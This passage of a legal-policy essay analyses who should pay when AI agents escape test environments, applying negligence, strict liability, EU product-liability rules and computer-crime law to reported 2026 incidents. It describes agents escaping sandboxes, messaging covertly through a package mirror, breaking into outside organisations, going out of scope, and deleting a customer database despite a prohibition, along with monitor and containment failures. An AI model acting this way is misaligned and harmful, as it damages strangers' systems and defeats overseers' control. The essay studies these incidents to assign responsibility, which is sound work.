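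Someone also has to act on an alert. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious scanning inside its research environment. Staff traced it to agents that were using the package mirror to exchange messages and get into other parts of the network, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI has since given staff who are paged the option to end experiments themselves, and is working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers.

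### A test that could settle the matter

An independent body could test agents from several companies in sealed copies of a working harness, on tasks that no developer has seen. Before starting, it would decide which actions counted as harmful. It would run each task once with the permitted scope stated and once without, and count every harmful action, including those that never reached the checker. Repeating the runs with the checker switched off would show how much of the protection came from the model.

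The test would need a large number of ordinary tasks as well as attacks. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 100,000 harmless actions would produce about 100 alarms, enough to estimate the rate reasonably well. As with sandbox escapes, a checker that caught all of 300 independent harmful cases could still have a miss rate of about 1%. Human attackers would also get a fixed number of tries and could change their approach after each refusal. The results should list which cases each checker missed, so that an operator could choose two checkers that miss different cases. Experienced engineers reviewing commands on systems they know well would provide a fairer human comparison than paid testers.

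Monitors need a separate test. The testers could insert harmless imitations of an attack into a laboratory's normal workload without warning the people on call, then measure how long it took someone to stop the run. If staff investigated an alert and then let the run continue, as they did on 27 June, that would count as a failure.

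## The view that running unreviewed output is negligent

Every check measured so far lets some harmful instructions through, so some operators will eventually damage a stranger's computers. One view is that the operator should pay for the damage, because a model's text does nothing until a harness runs it, and the operator decides whether to run it, on which machine and with which credentials. The stranger has no say in these decisions and usually doesn't know that the test is taking place.

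The model itself cannot answer for it. Existing law places duties on persons, and AI agents aren't persons. Telling them to follow the law is at present a bit like telling cows to, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*

Making AI agents legal persons might not help victims much. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan, who points out that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but always through human officeholders whom a court could question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that courts can attribute an agent's conduct to humans without granting the agent any legal status. The law firm Jones Walker explains that the people held responsible could include developers, deployers and users.

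In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) regard AI programs as technologies that some people use and that affect others. They argue that using an AI agent in place of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care. If a company gave an unsupervised contractor the password to a live database and the contractor deleted a customer's records, the company would have to justify giving out the password. The same should hold if it gave the password to an AI agent. Good intentions would be no defence, because Ayres and Balkin would compare the company's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done.

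In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan considers whether the model was careful to be the wrong question. If a model tells someone that a poisonous mushroom is edible because its developer supplied a faulty database, the model may have reasoned well from what it had, but the developer may still have been careless. Similarly, the prompts in Anthropic's tests told Claude it had no internet access. Whether or not Claude had good reason to think it was in a simulation, someone had left the connection open and nobody had checked.

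### Duty, breach, causation and damage

Negligence in the United States is mostly state law, so the details vary. According to Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, a claimant usually has to show that it is more likely than not that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the law recognises.

Duty is usually the easiest element of negligence to establish. Section 7(a) of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, provides that people ordinarily owe reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. An article in Lawfare explains that this duty covers other people's property and extends to everyone foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. An operator therefore can't escape the duty just because it had no dealings with the company its agent attacked. According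 to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only tort that clearly applies to AI developers today, and it covers models that escape from a test environment before anyone has sold or released them.

Breach means falling short of reasonable care. Choi notes that the standard is the same for an unpaid hobbyist and a paid expert, and that neither can plead ignorance of a commonly used technique. But reasonable care doesn't require using techniques from cutting-edge research that few people have put into practice. So an operator would struggle to excuse never checking whether a sandbox had an internet connection, but could more easily defend not using CaMeL. Choi would also hold users at fault for careless use of a model that someone else trained.

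To prove causation, the claimant has to show that the harm would not have happened without the breach. The answer depends on which precaution was missing. A network test from every machine would have found the open routes in Anthropic's exercises, so an operator who skipped it could hardly deny the connection. It is harder to blame the harm on a failure to read each command. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands put in front of them, so a reader would probably have approved a single harmful command anyway. A longer attack gives the reader more chances. With five dangerous commands and independent decisions, the chance of rejecting at least one is

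1 − 0.864^5 ≈ 52%

which is just over the "more likely than not" threshold, although rejecting one command need not prevent the damage from the other four.

Finally, negligence requires an actual injury. Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone. The driver may get a ticket but hasn't committed the tort of negligence. Likewise, a researcher who runs an agent's commands on an unprotected laptop for years without harming anyone else hasn't committed the tort.

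### Learned Hand and the missing bargee

The best-known test for breach comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, was moored at a Manhattan pier with five other barges tied up outside her. Two men from the tug *Carroll* adjusted her mooring lines, then cast off a line connecting her group to the next one. Soon afterwards all six barges broke loose. The *Anna C* struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her, and she sank.

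Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The bargee, the man employed to look after it, had left 21 hours before it broke loose. The court therefore had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless too.

Judge Learned Hand reduced the question to three quantities: the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if she did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

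B < P × L

Hand added that the danger varies with time and place and is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour. He accepted that a bargee must be able to go ashore sometimes. The court held only that, in a busy wartime harbour, the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours.

The owner recovered all the damages from the collision, because the bargee could not have prevented it, but only two-thirds of the damages from the sinking, which he could have prevented. A monitor in a harness may likewise be unable to stop the first break-in, but it can keep an agent from spending days inside someone else's network. An operator who ran the harness without a monitor might then be at fault for the additional damage, even if nobody was at fault for the break-in.

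### Hand's test applied to Anthropic's runs

Anthropic's July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, which gives a rough value for P. Suppose that each harmful run caused a loss of $2 million, a figure chosen purely for illustration. The expected loss is

(6 / 141,006) × $2,000,000 ≈ $85 per run

or $12 million in total. Suppose also that the operator could have taken any of these precautions:

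| Precaution | Cost per run | Total cost | Harmful runs it must prevent to be worth its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network validation before the tests | $0.71 | $100,000 | 0.05 |
| Automated monitoring | $5 | $705,000 | 0.35 |
| A person reading every run | $200 | $28.2 million | 14.1 |

Network validation would be worth its cost even if there were only a 5% chance of a single harmful run in the whole programme, provided that it prevented that run. Monitoring is worth its cost if it prevents about 6% of the expected loss. Reading everything would have to prevent 14 harmful runs to be worth its cost, but only six are expected, so Hand's test would not require it even if the readers caught every one.

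The operator should weigh the cost of each further precaution against the loss that remains after the cheaper ones. If network validation prevents 90% of the expected loss, $1.2 million remains. A monitor that stops two-thirds of that saves $800,000, which justifies its $705,000 cost. But if validation prevents 95%, only $600,000 remains, and even a perfect monitor would cost more than it saved.

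Starting with the monitor doesn't excuse skipping validation. If the monitor prevents two-thirds of the original harm, $4 million in harm remains, which is 40 times the cost of testing the network.

An operator can therefore reasonably decline to read every command, but will find it very hard to justify leaving the network untested. Running without a monitor is defensible only if the operator has evidence that the containment is extremely good. One mistaken network test can leave every run in the same environment exposed, so it would be risky to assume a 95% success rate without checking it.

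Human review becomes affordable if people read only the runs that a monitor flags. If the monitor flags one run in 1,000, reading the 141 flagged runs at $200 each costs $28,200. That is worth paying even for a 1.5% chance of preventing one $2 million loss.

Monitoring also requires more than keeping records. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler argues that stored records are a control only if someone reviews them or they trigger alerts. Anthropic already had the transcripts of its incidents but didn't search them until OpenAI's disclosure.

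### How much depends on the numbers

The result doesn't depend on the exact loss. Four of the six runs affected the same company, so a court might count three incidents and an expected loss of $6 million. Validation alone or monitoring alone would still be worth its cost, and reading everything would look even less reasonable. With six harmful runs, reading everything would pay for itself only if the average loss exceeded $4.7 million, the readers caught every case, and the operator had no cheaper precaution.

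Hindsight is a bigger problem. Anthropic calculated its rate after the incidents, while a court should judge what an operator could reasonably have expected beforehand. This matters mainly for monitoring, because an operator who honestly expected one harmful run in ten million would have had much less reason to use it. Network validation is justified even at very low probabilities.

Test conditions can also change whether it is worthwhile for a person to read the output. AISI's hacking test with open internet access produced harmful actions in 10 of 122 runs. Reading all 122 at $200 each would have cost $24,400, which would have been worthwhile if it prevented an average loss of $2,500 per harmful run. AISI found no real-world harm, but several cases came close. An agent with open internet access and a hacking task needs closer watching than one in a sealed sandbox.

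The burden of a precaution includes more than money. Keeping cyber classifiers on during a capability test costs little but can spoil the measurement. Ramakrishnan prefers a negligence standard partly because it allows for benefits to people outside the company, and the public benefits from knowing which models are dangerous. Switching the classifiers off can therefore be reasonable, but it raises P, the probability of harm, which strengthens the case for spending money on containment.

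### Why common practice is no defence

In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit rejected a common-practice defense about radios, and an operator who argues that everyone runs agents this way is making a similar argument. In March 1928 the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Crews of other tows had heard the weather forecast and taken shelter. The crews of these two tugs missed it because the only radios aboard were personal ones that didn't work.

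Only one company supplied its coastal tugs with radios as a rule. Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, a summary for an economics course, excerpts a passage in which Hand accepts that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice. But he adds that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts have the final say on what is required. An adequate radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and some operators already had one, so the court held the tugs liable. Judges elsewhere have since relied on the Second Circuit's reasoning, including in Ohio litigation over a train derailment.

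Harness operators can get a container or a microVM at least as easily as tug owners could get a radio. gVisor and Firecracker are free, and OpenAI was already using gVisor in 2021. An operator who still runs untrusted code directly on a machine full of credentials can't defend this by saying that many researchers do the same.

Custom still counts as evidence. Models from three laboratories reached the internet through Irregular's tests, which suggests that customers did not routinely check these connections. A defendant could argue from this that skipping the check was normal, and the claimant could answer that it takes only minutes. Custom can also change to an operator's disadvantage. Now that Anthropic tells its partners to verify their networks and OpenAI requires microVMs in its research environment, operators who do neither will find that harder to justify.

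Choi suggests that the standard used for professionals might suit AI better. Courts generally judge doctors and lawyers by the customs of their profession, and accept a minority school of thought even when other practitioners strongly disagree. For test harnesses, this standard would protect an operator who chose gVisor over a virtual machine, since specialists disagree about which is stronger, but it wouldn't protect an operator whose practices were obviously unacceptable.

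Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that lawyers have struggled to bring negligence claims over software because the standard of care is hard to define. This is a serious problem for a claim that a company trained its model badly, but a less serious one for a claim that it ran the model in an untested sandbox. Specialists already agree that hostile code shouldn't run directly on the host's kernel, and whether a machine had an internet connection is a question of fact.

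### Proving carelessness from outside

A victim can rarely see how the operator configured the harness. Lowenstein Sandler notes that in both the OpenAI and the Anthropic incidents, the party that caused the harm held the main record of what happened.

Under the old doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), set out in section 17 of the Restatement, a jury may infer negligence from an accident of a type that ordinarily results from negligence by people in the defendant's position. Ramakrishnan proposes a clearer rule for AI, under which a jury could find a developer negligent without further evidence if its model did something closely comparable to a serious human crime or intentional wrong. The developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care. No such rule exists yet. Expert witnesses may also be hard to find, since many specialists have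 worked for the laboratories or depend on them for access to models.

Good records can help a careful operator, who can produce the results of a network test and show who reviewed them. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues from case studies in fields such as aviation and nuclear energy that transparency reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers.

Ramakrishnan is less optimistic, and warns that the prospect of liability discourages companies from investigating and disclosing harm. When Anthropic searched its transcripts and published the results, it gave claimants the number they need for Hand's formula. Claimants would have had much less to work with if the company had never looked. Ramakrishnan therefore suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against developers who harm someone and fail to investigate or disclose it.

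### Whether the model's decision breaks the chain

A careless operator is liable only if the carelessness is closely enough connected to the harm, a requirement lawyers call proximate cause. An unforeseeable act by someone else can break that connection, and an operator might argue that the agent's own decision to attack an outsider was such an act.

Choi finds this argument weak. A developer who releases a volatile system without proper controls probably remains responsible even if nobody could have predicted exactly what the system would do, because only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable.

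In OpenAI's July test, for example, one of the flaws in the package mirror was a zero-day, so the company could not have predicted that exact route to the internet. But according to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the test's purpose was to prompt models to pursue advanced exploitation, without the usual safeguards. If agents get out of such a test, the most obvious danger is that they will break into another organisation. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about personal injuries caused by autonomous agents, argues more generally that developers should not escape responsibility just because the path to the harm was new or obscure.

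The two shipping cases support this reasoning. In *Carroll Towing*, someone else had mishandled the mooring lines, but the court thought the barge's owner should have expected careless work in such a busy harbour. In *The T. J. Hooper*, the court observed that March gales were not unusual on that coast and that barges had to be ready for them. An operator whose benchmark is full of strangers' code can similarly expect that some of it may contain a planted instruction. Choi notes that courts have sometimes treated hijackers as a foreseeable danger.

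The malicious package that Claude published raises a harder version of the question, because the victims' own systems downloaded and ran it. Those systems routinely collected new packages from the public registry, so it was predictable that they would download and run one published there. It is less clear how far responsibility should extend for losses across each company's network.

Operators have a better defence when nothing about the task or the model suggested the danger. If a HumanEval answer had broken out of gVisor through an unknown flaw in 2021, few people would have expected it from a model that was writing short Python functions. An agent that attacks a package server because it can't finish a spreadsheet is somewhere between foreseeable and unforeseeable, and the operator's defence would depend largely on what it had seen its agents do before.

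### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has written part of this reasoning into law. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, effective 1 January 2026. The section bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Because it includes the word "used", it also covers operators who run another company's model.

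The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), acknowledged that no defendant was known to have won with this defence. Its example of an attempt came from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-price flight to his grandmother's funeral and apply for a discount afterwards. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02.

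TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill might exclude legitimate evidence. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which evidence defendants could still present, according to the Senate's later analysis, also titled *AB 316* (2025). The final law lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or organisations.

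The law therefore falls far short of making operators liable for everything their agents do. The claimant still has to prove every element of negligence. A company can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own, but it can argue that no reasonable operator would have foreseen the attack. In practice, the two arguments may rely on much of the same evidence about how surprising the agent's behaviour was, so judges will have to stop defendants from using foreseeability to revive the barred defence.

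### When the victim has lost only money

A claimant who proves carelessness and causation may still recover nothing if the loss is purely financial. Lost wages after an injury are recoverable because they follow from physical harm. But courts often reject claims for lost profits or goodwill alone, because such losses can spread almost without limit and because, as Choi explains, judges often think contracts should deal with them.

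Ramakrishnan traces the rule to two cases. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly dropped a steamboat's propeller, but the Supreme Court held that the dock wasn't liable to a third party who had a contract with the boat's owner. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court denied compensation to a lender who had relied on a careless audit. The modern Restatement keeps the general rule and typically allows recovery only when the parties have some special relationship.

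To show how badly existing doctrine fits AI, Ramakrishnan imagines a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and starts giving investment tips. Someone who loses money on the tips has no claim against the trader. The doctrine doesn't distinguish the parrot from an AI agent that defrauds people because its developer was careless, even though most people would see an important difference.

The rule is a serious obstacle for victims of an escaped agent. Ramakrishnan describes a model that repeatedly enters a company's database without destroying anything, forcing the company to spend heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. If the model were a legal person, its intrusions might violate the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but Ramakrishnan concludes that tort law currently offers the company no redress. An organisation such as Hugging Face could similarly be unable to recover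 much of what it spends on investigating a break-in and replacing stolen credentials.

A victim might have a stronger claim if a court treated deleted data as damaged property. PocketOS lost its own database to an agent it ran, so it was partly the victim of its own choices. The rental companies that used its software were outsiders, but they probably lost business rather than property during the 30 hours of disruption, so they would have to rely mainly on their contracts with PocketOS.

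Choi reports that a minority of courts allow claims for financial loss if there is a clear way to limit them, and that courts have also made an exception for data breaches. This might help the company that Claude Opus 4.7 took email addresses and chat histories from, or the people whose data it took, although courts often dismiss privacy harms as too speculative.

Ramakrishnan would close the gap by requiring developers to take care not to create and release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a human did them. *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) offers some support for this. In that case, New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. The loss was purely financial, but the bank knew or should have known that the employee was a particular risk. A court could apply similar reasoning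 to a laboratory that kept running agents after seeing them break into other systems.

Until courts or legislatures make such a change, the rule weakens the incentive that negligence law is supposed to create. Suppose victims in the worked example could recover only 5% of each $2 million loss. The operator's expected bill would fall from $12 million to $600,000. A company that cared only about its own costs would then not pay $705,000 for monitoring, even if it would prevent millions of dollars of damage to other people. The company would still have good reason to spend $100,000 on testing the network.

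## The view that responsibility lies elsewhere, or needs no fault

A victim who can't recover damages from a careless operator will look for someone else to sue, and the operator will often blame someone else too. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists the model's maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task. Some lawyers would prefer to make whoever builds or runs advanced AI pay for the harm it does, whether or not they were careless.

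### A customer who bought the agent

PocketOS bought its coding agent and hadn't trained the model that deleted its database. A customer in this position can't retrain the model or see how the developer trained it, which is a good reason to make the developer pay for the damage. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that frontier laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, although companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share if their choices contributed to the harm.

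In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 often tried to escape its sandbox during ordinary work, and Mythos 5.1 never did. This supports Lior's view, since only the developer could have made that change to the model.

A model's developer doesn't choose where a customer runs the model or which passwords it can find there. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly fine-tunes a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets a wrong diagnosis as a result. The university may owe compensation, but Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the original developer liable unless the developer had reason to expect the carelessness. A general-purpose model can go into so many products that its developer can't foresee, or insure against, every mistake its customers might make. California's Supreme Court raised a similar concern about insurance in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012),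 when it refused to hold the maker of a non-defective component liable for a dangerous product that another company had built with it.

This objection is stronger against claims about a customer's carelessness than against claims about the model's behaviour. If a model malfunctions egregiously, Ramakrishnan would infer that the developer either missed a serious risk it should have detected or knew of the risk and released the model anyway. Both kinds of claim could be true of PocketOS, where the agent ignored a prohibition and also had access to a credential it should never have been able to reach.

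Responsibility is harder to assign for open models, which anyone can download. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), it can no longer monitor or correct the model, and a user with modest skill can remove the safeguards. The victim may not be able to show which model caused the damage, because the developer has no log of its use.

### A partner that built the test

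Moon (2026) reports in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* that Meta blamed a mistake by its evaluation partner after one of Meta's models broke into an outside organisation. The partner, Irregular, doesn't dispute the mistake. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg in November that nobody had configured the isolation controls for the tests and that Irregular fixed this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

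The laboratories had hired a specialist to build a sealed environment, but the environment it delivered had an open connection. American law usually doesn't hold a customer liable for an independent contractor's negligence, so a laboratory could argue that the victim should sue the contractor, Irregular.

However, that rule has exceptions for inherently dangerous work, and a laboratory can also be careless itself. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer gives a trusted outside tester a model that is too dangerous to release. A malicious insider at the tester steals the model, and the developer would have learned from ordinary checks that the tester was compromised. The developer can be liable for negligence because it skipped those checks. By the same reasoning, a laboratory could be liable for sending a hacking model into an untested network when testing it would have taken minutes.

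Lowenstein Sandler notes that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until additional monitoring revealed it. But Irregular's error doesn't explain Anthropic's decision to run the models without its usual safeguards. The error is therefore a poor reason to refuse a victim compensation, though the laboratories have good reason to recover some of their costs from Irregular.

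### Flawed components and open doors

OpenAI's agents needed other people's mistakes to reach Hugging Face, including the flaw in the package mirror, the exposed access tokens and the unprotected program on Modal. According to Axios' *Scoop*, Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said that Modal's platform "was not compromised in any way" and blamed the customer for leaving an endpoint (an address at which a program accepts requests) open to anyone.

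There is a sensible argument for making these people pay a share. Modal's customer could easily have required a login. The maker of a widely used package server can fix a flaw once for everybody, whereas otherwise each operator would have to build its own defence. Both would have little financial reason to be careful if they never had to pay.

A flaw doesn't prove carelessness, since competent programmers also write flawed software. According to Lewis Silkin, OpenAI told the vendor about the zero-day as part of its response to the attack, and a vendor can't repair a flaw that no one has found. Modal's customer was also a victim, because the agents broke into its container and used it.

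Courts sometimes blame a person whose property a criminal has misused. Ramakrishnan cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's Supreme Court held that an organisation possessing anthrax had a duty to guard it against theft and criminal use. But the danger of stolen anthrax is obvious, and few people who left a benchmark program open in 2026 would have expected an AI agent to use it as a base for attacking another company, though that excuse will be weaker in future cases.

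### Dividing one loss

Under comparative fault, a jury divides the blame by percentage among all the careless parties, including the victim. The barge's owner in *Carroll Towing* similarly lost part of the damages.

Suppose that an agent causes a loss of $1 million. The jury puts 60% of the blame on the laboratory, 25% on its testing partner and 15% on the victim, whose stolen credentials opened far more than they needed to. The victim can then recover at most

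$1,000,000 × (1 − 0.15) = $850,000

Who pays depends on the local rule. If liability is several, each defendant owes only its own share, so the laboratory pays $600,000 and the partner $250,000. If the partner is bankrupt, the victim loses that $250,000. If liability is joint and several, the victim can collect the whole $850,000 from the laboratory, which then has to pursue the partner for the $250,000.

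The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* predicts that defendants will bring claims against one another in this way. One expert in the article compares such a defendant to a shop that pays a homeowner for a faulty item and then sues the manufacturer. California bars defendants from blaming the AI, but it still allows evidence of "comparative fault", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. A laboratory sued there could still argue that Irregular was partly at fault for leaving the network open.

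Shared fault describes the 2026 incidents better than blaming any one party does, but it is expensive to prove. The victim may have to investigate several companies, each with its own records and a reason to blame the others. If all of them took reasonable care, the victim gets no compensation.

### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil proposes treating the development of frontier AI much as the law already treats blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. If rubble from a blast hits a passer-by, or the tiger bites off someone's hand, the person responsible has to pay even if they took reasonable precautions.

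Under the Third Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. The Second Restatement was more flexible and treated common usage as one of six factors.

As Ramakrishnan presents it, Weil's argument runs as follows:

1. Some dangerous behaviour emerges from training in ways that current science can't predict or prevent.
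2. Negligence law asks which reasonable precaution the defendant left out. For behaviour of this kind there may have been none.
3. A careful developer then pays nothing for the remaining risk, and strangers bear it.
4. A developer that had to pay for the remaining harm would consider it when deciding whether to go ahead at all.

Driving is the textbook illustration of the last step. A lorry driver who takes a long, pretty route to the shops puts more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury call that negligent. A driver who had to pay for every injury would have a reason to consider whether the view was worth the extra risk. Similarly, a court applying negligence law would mostly examine how carefully OpenAI ran its hacking test, while strict liability would also give the company a reason to consider whether it needed tens of thousands of agents.

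Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, also considers strict liability appropriate, because AI's creators admit that they don't know what their technology can do. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, calls the OpenAI attack a perfect example of the problem and suggests that the company hosting a model and the person using it might be jointly and severally liable. Under strict liability, juries would no longer have to work out from cutting-edge research what reasonable care requires. Kevin Frazier, an AI law fellow at the University of Texas to whom Weil (2025) replies in *The Case for AI Liability*, thinks it is too early to rely on existing tort law because the norms of AI are still forming. Strict liability would answer part of this objection because it doesn't depend on those norms.

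The doctrine as it stands fits a test harness badly. Porcaro concedes that it has traditionally covered injuries and damaged property rather than stolen data and financial loss. Coding agents are already in common use, which also counts against applying it. Tests of unreleased models without safeguards are rarer, but Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many more developers. Courts have also generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not those who sell them, so it might cover a laboratory that runs its own model but not a developer whose customer runs one.

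The doctrine is for risks that remain after everyone has been careful, but ordinary precautions would have prevented most of the known incidents in 2026. That is a reason to enforce ordinary care before concluding that it isn't enough.

Ramakrishnan also rejects the second step of Weil's argument, because a court can find that going ahead with an activity was itself negligent. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), Lord Reid said that people shouldn't play cricket on a ground where the game creates a substantial risk. A court could say the same of a hacking test that nobody knew how to contain. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that regard AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Weil's proposal would therefore probably need legislation.

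### Whether it would discourage safety testing

A capability test can be dangerous to strangers and useful to the public at the same time, and the laboratory receives only part of the benefit. In the earlier illustration of Hand's test, a laboratory spent $805,000 on network validation and monitoring, which left $400,000 of expected harm. Suppose that the test programme is worth $1 million to the laboratory and another $5 million to the public, which learns what the model can do. If the court considers the laboratory careful, its expected gain under negligence is

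$1,000,000 − $805,000 = $195,000

Under strict liability it also pays for the remaining harm, and the gain becomes a loss:

$1,000,000 − $805,000 − $400,000 = −$205,000

A laboratory that cared only about its own costs would cancel the programme, although the programme would leave society as a whole about $4.8 million better off.

Weil responds by proposing separate subsidies for the useful work. Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could aim subsidies precisely enough, given how many uses a general-purpose model has. That objection is good for models in general but weaker for capability tests, because a government can choose a particular test and pay for it. Strict liability could even encourage some testing, because a developer that had to pay for all the harm its model caused after release would have more reason to look for dangers beforehand.

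Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability would give companies even more reason not to look for harm, since evidence that the model caused damage would prove most of the claim. Under negligence, a thorough search can at least help show that the company was careful. If companies had to pay for any damage they found, voluntary searches like Anthropic's would be less attractive.

Strict liability can also fail to deter losses larger than a developer could pay for. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion choosing between releasing a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage and a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Negligence gives it some reason, because extra care might persuade a jury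 that it owes nothing. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes Weil's remedy, which adds compulsory insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. The same problem arises on a smaller scale whenever a testing company or a hobbyist could cause more damage than it could pay for.

### Product liability and the EU's new directive

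Product liability makes a manufacturer or seller pay for harm from a defective product, in some cases without proof of carelessness. American courts haven't settled whether software counts as a product, though a federal trial court in Florida held in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) that a chatbot did.

Even if that view prevails, Ramakrishnan explains, the doctrine applies only to products that someone has sold or commercially distributed. A laboratory that tests its own unreleased model has done neither, and the same is true of one that gives the model to an outside tester to learn what it can do. The doctrine also focuses the jury on the product's design, but an open network connection isn't part of a model's design. The doctrine fits best when a company buys a coding agent and the agent misbehaves in normal use.

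The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles the first question by defining software as a product. The March 2024 text includes software however a supplier provides it, and gives AI systems as an example. As corrected in May 2026, the directive covers products placed on the market or put into service "after 8 December 2026", which means from 9 December, so it does not cover the models in this year's incidents, which their developers were already using.

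An internal research model could fall under the directive in future. The definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product "for their own use". Even without selling a product, a company puts it into service when it first uses it in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, if nobody has placed it on the market before. A laboratory that tests a model only on American machines could therefore defend itself by proving that it never put the model into service in the Union. If it ran the test in Dublin, a court would have to decide whether testing a model before its release is a commercial activity, because the definitions don't specify this.

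The victim also has to be a human being, which rules out a claim by Hugging Face as a company. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, but it excludes data used for professional purposes and property used exclusively for them. If an agent deleted someone's family photographs, the owner might have a claim, but the rental companies that lost access to their PocketOS records would not. The directive also doesn't cover the mere copying of private data.

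People who do qualify get considerable help. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary circumstances. The manufacturer can't reduce what it owes a victim because a third party also made a mistake, such as leaving an endpoint open, although the victim's own fault may still reduce the amount.

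Manufacturers can still escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This defence might excuse the same unpredictable behaviour that Weil wants developers to pay for.

### Why computer-crime law fits badly

A person who did to Hugging Face what the agents did would probably have committed a crime. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also allows victims to sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a victim must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. An escaped agent can easily cause that much loss, but it is much harder to show that its operator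 intended the access.

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that a user who shopped on Amazon through Perplexity's AI agent, the Assistant, had "accessed" the site with the agent's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win its suit against Perplexity. The Assistant took screenshots on the user's own computer and sent them to Perplexity, whose servers sent back instructions for moving around the site but never contacted Amazon's servers directly. The court was deciding only whether to keep a temporary order in place, and it left open whether more autonomous agents might produce a different result.

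A laboratory's test differs in the ways the court considered important. No customer asks the agent to visit anyone's computer, and the traffic comes from machines that the laboratory or its partner controls. A court might therefore find that the laboratory accessed the victim's computer. But OpenAI meant its agents to attack test machines and had tried to block their access to the internet, so it is hard to argue that it intended to enter Hugging Face. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, which would be damning if a human employee had done so. According to the Independent Tribune, no court has decided how to establish intent when a program chooses to go out of scope.

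Ordinary users could face the same problem. Axios describes an Australian who asked an agent to get a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the user might be the one who accessed the system, even though they only asked for a place.

A criminal case would be no easier to win. Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026) reports Calo's view that prosecution is unlikely to succeed because the company would have to be at least reckless, which Calo describes as being substantially certain that the crime would happen and building or prompting the system anyway. Computer-crime law is therefore poorly suited to an operator that made an honest mistake, though a company that repeats the mistake will find it harder to show that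 it is innocent.

### Contracts and insurance

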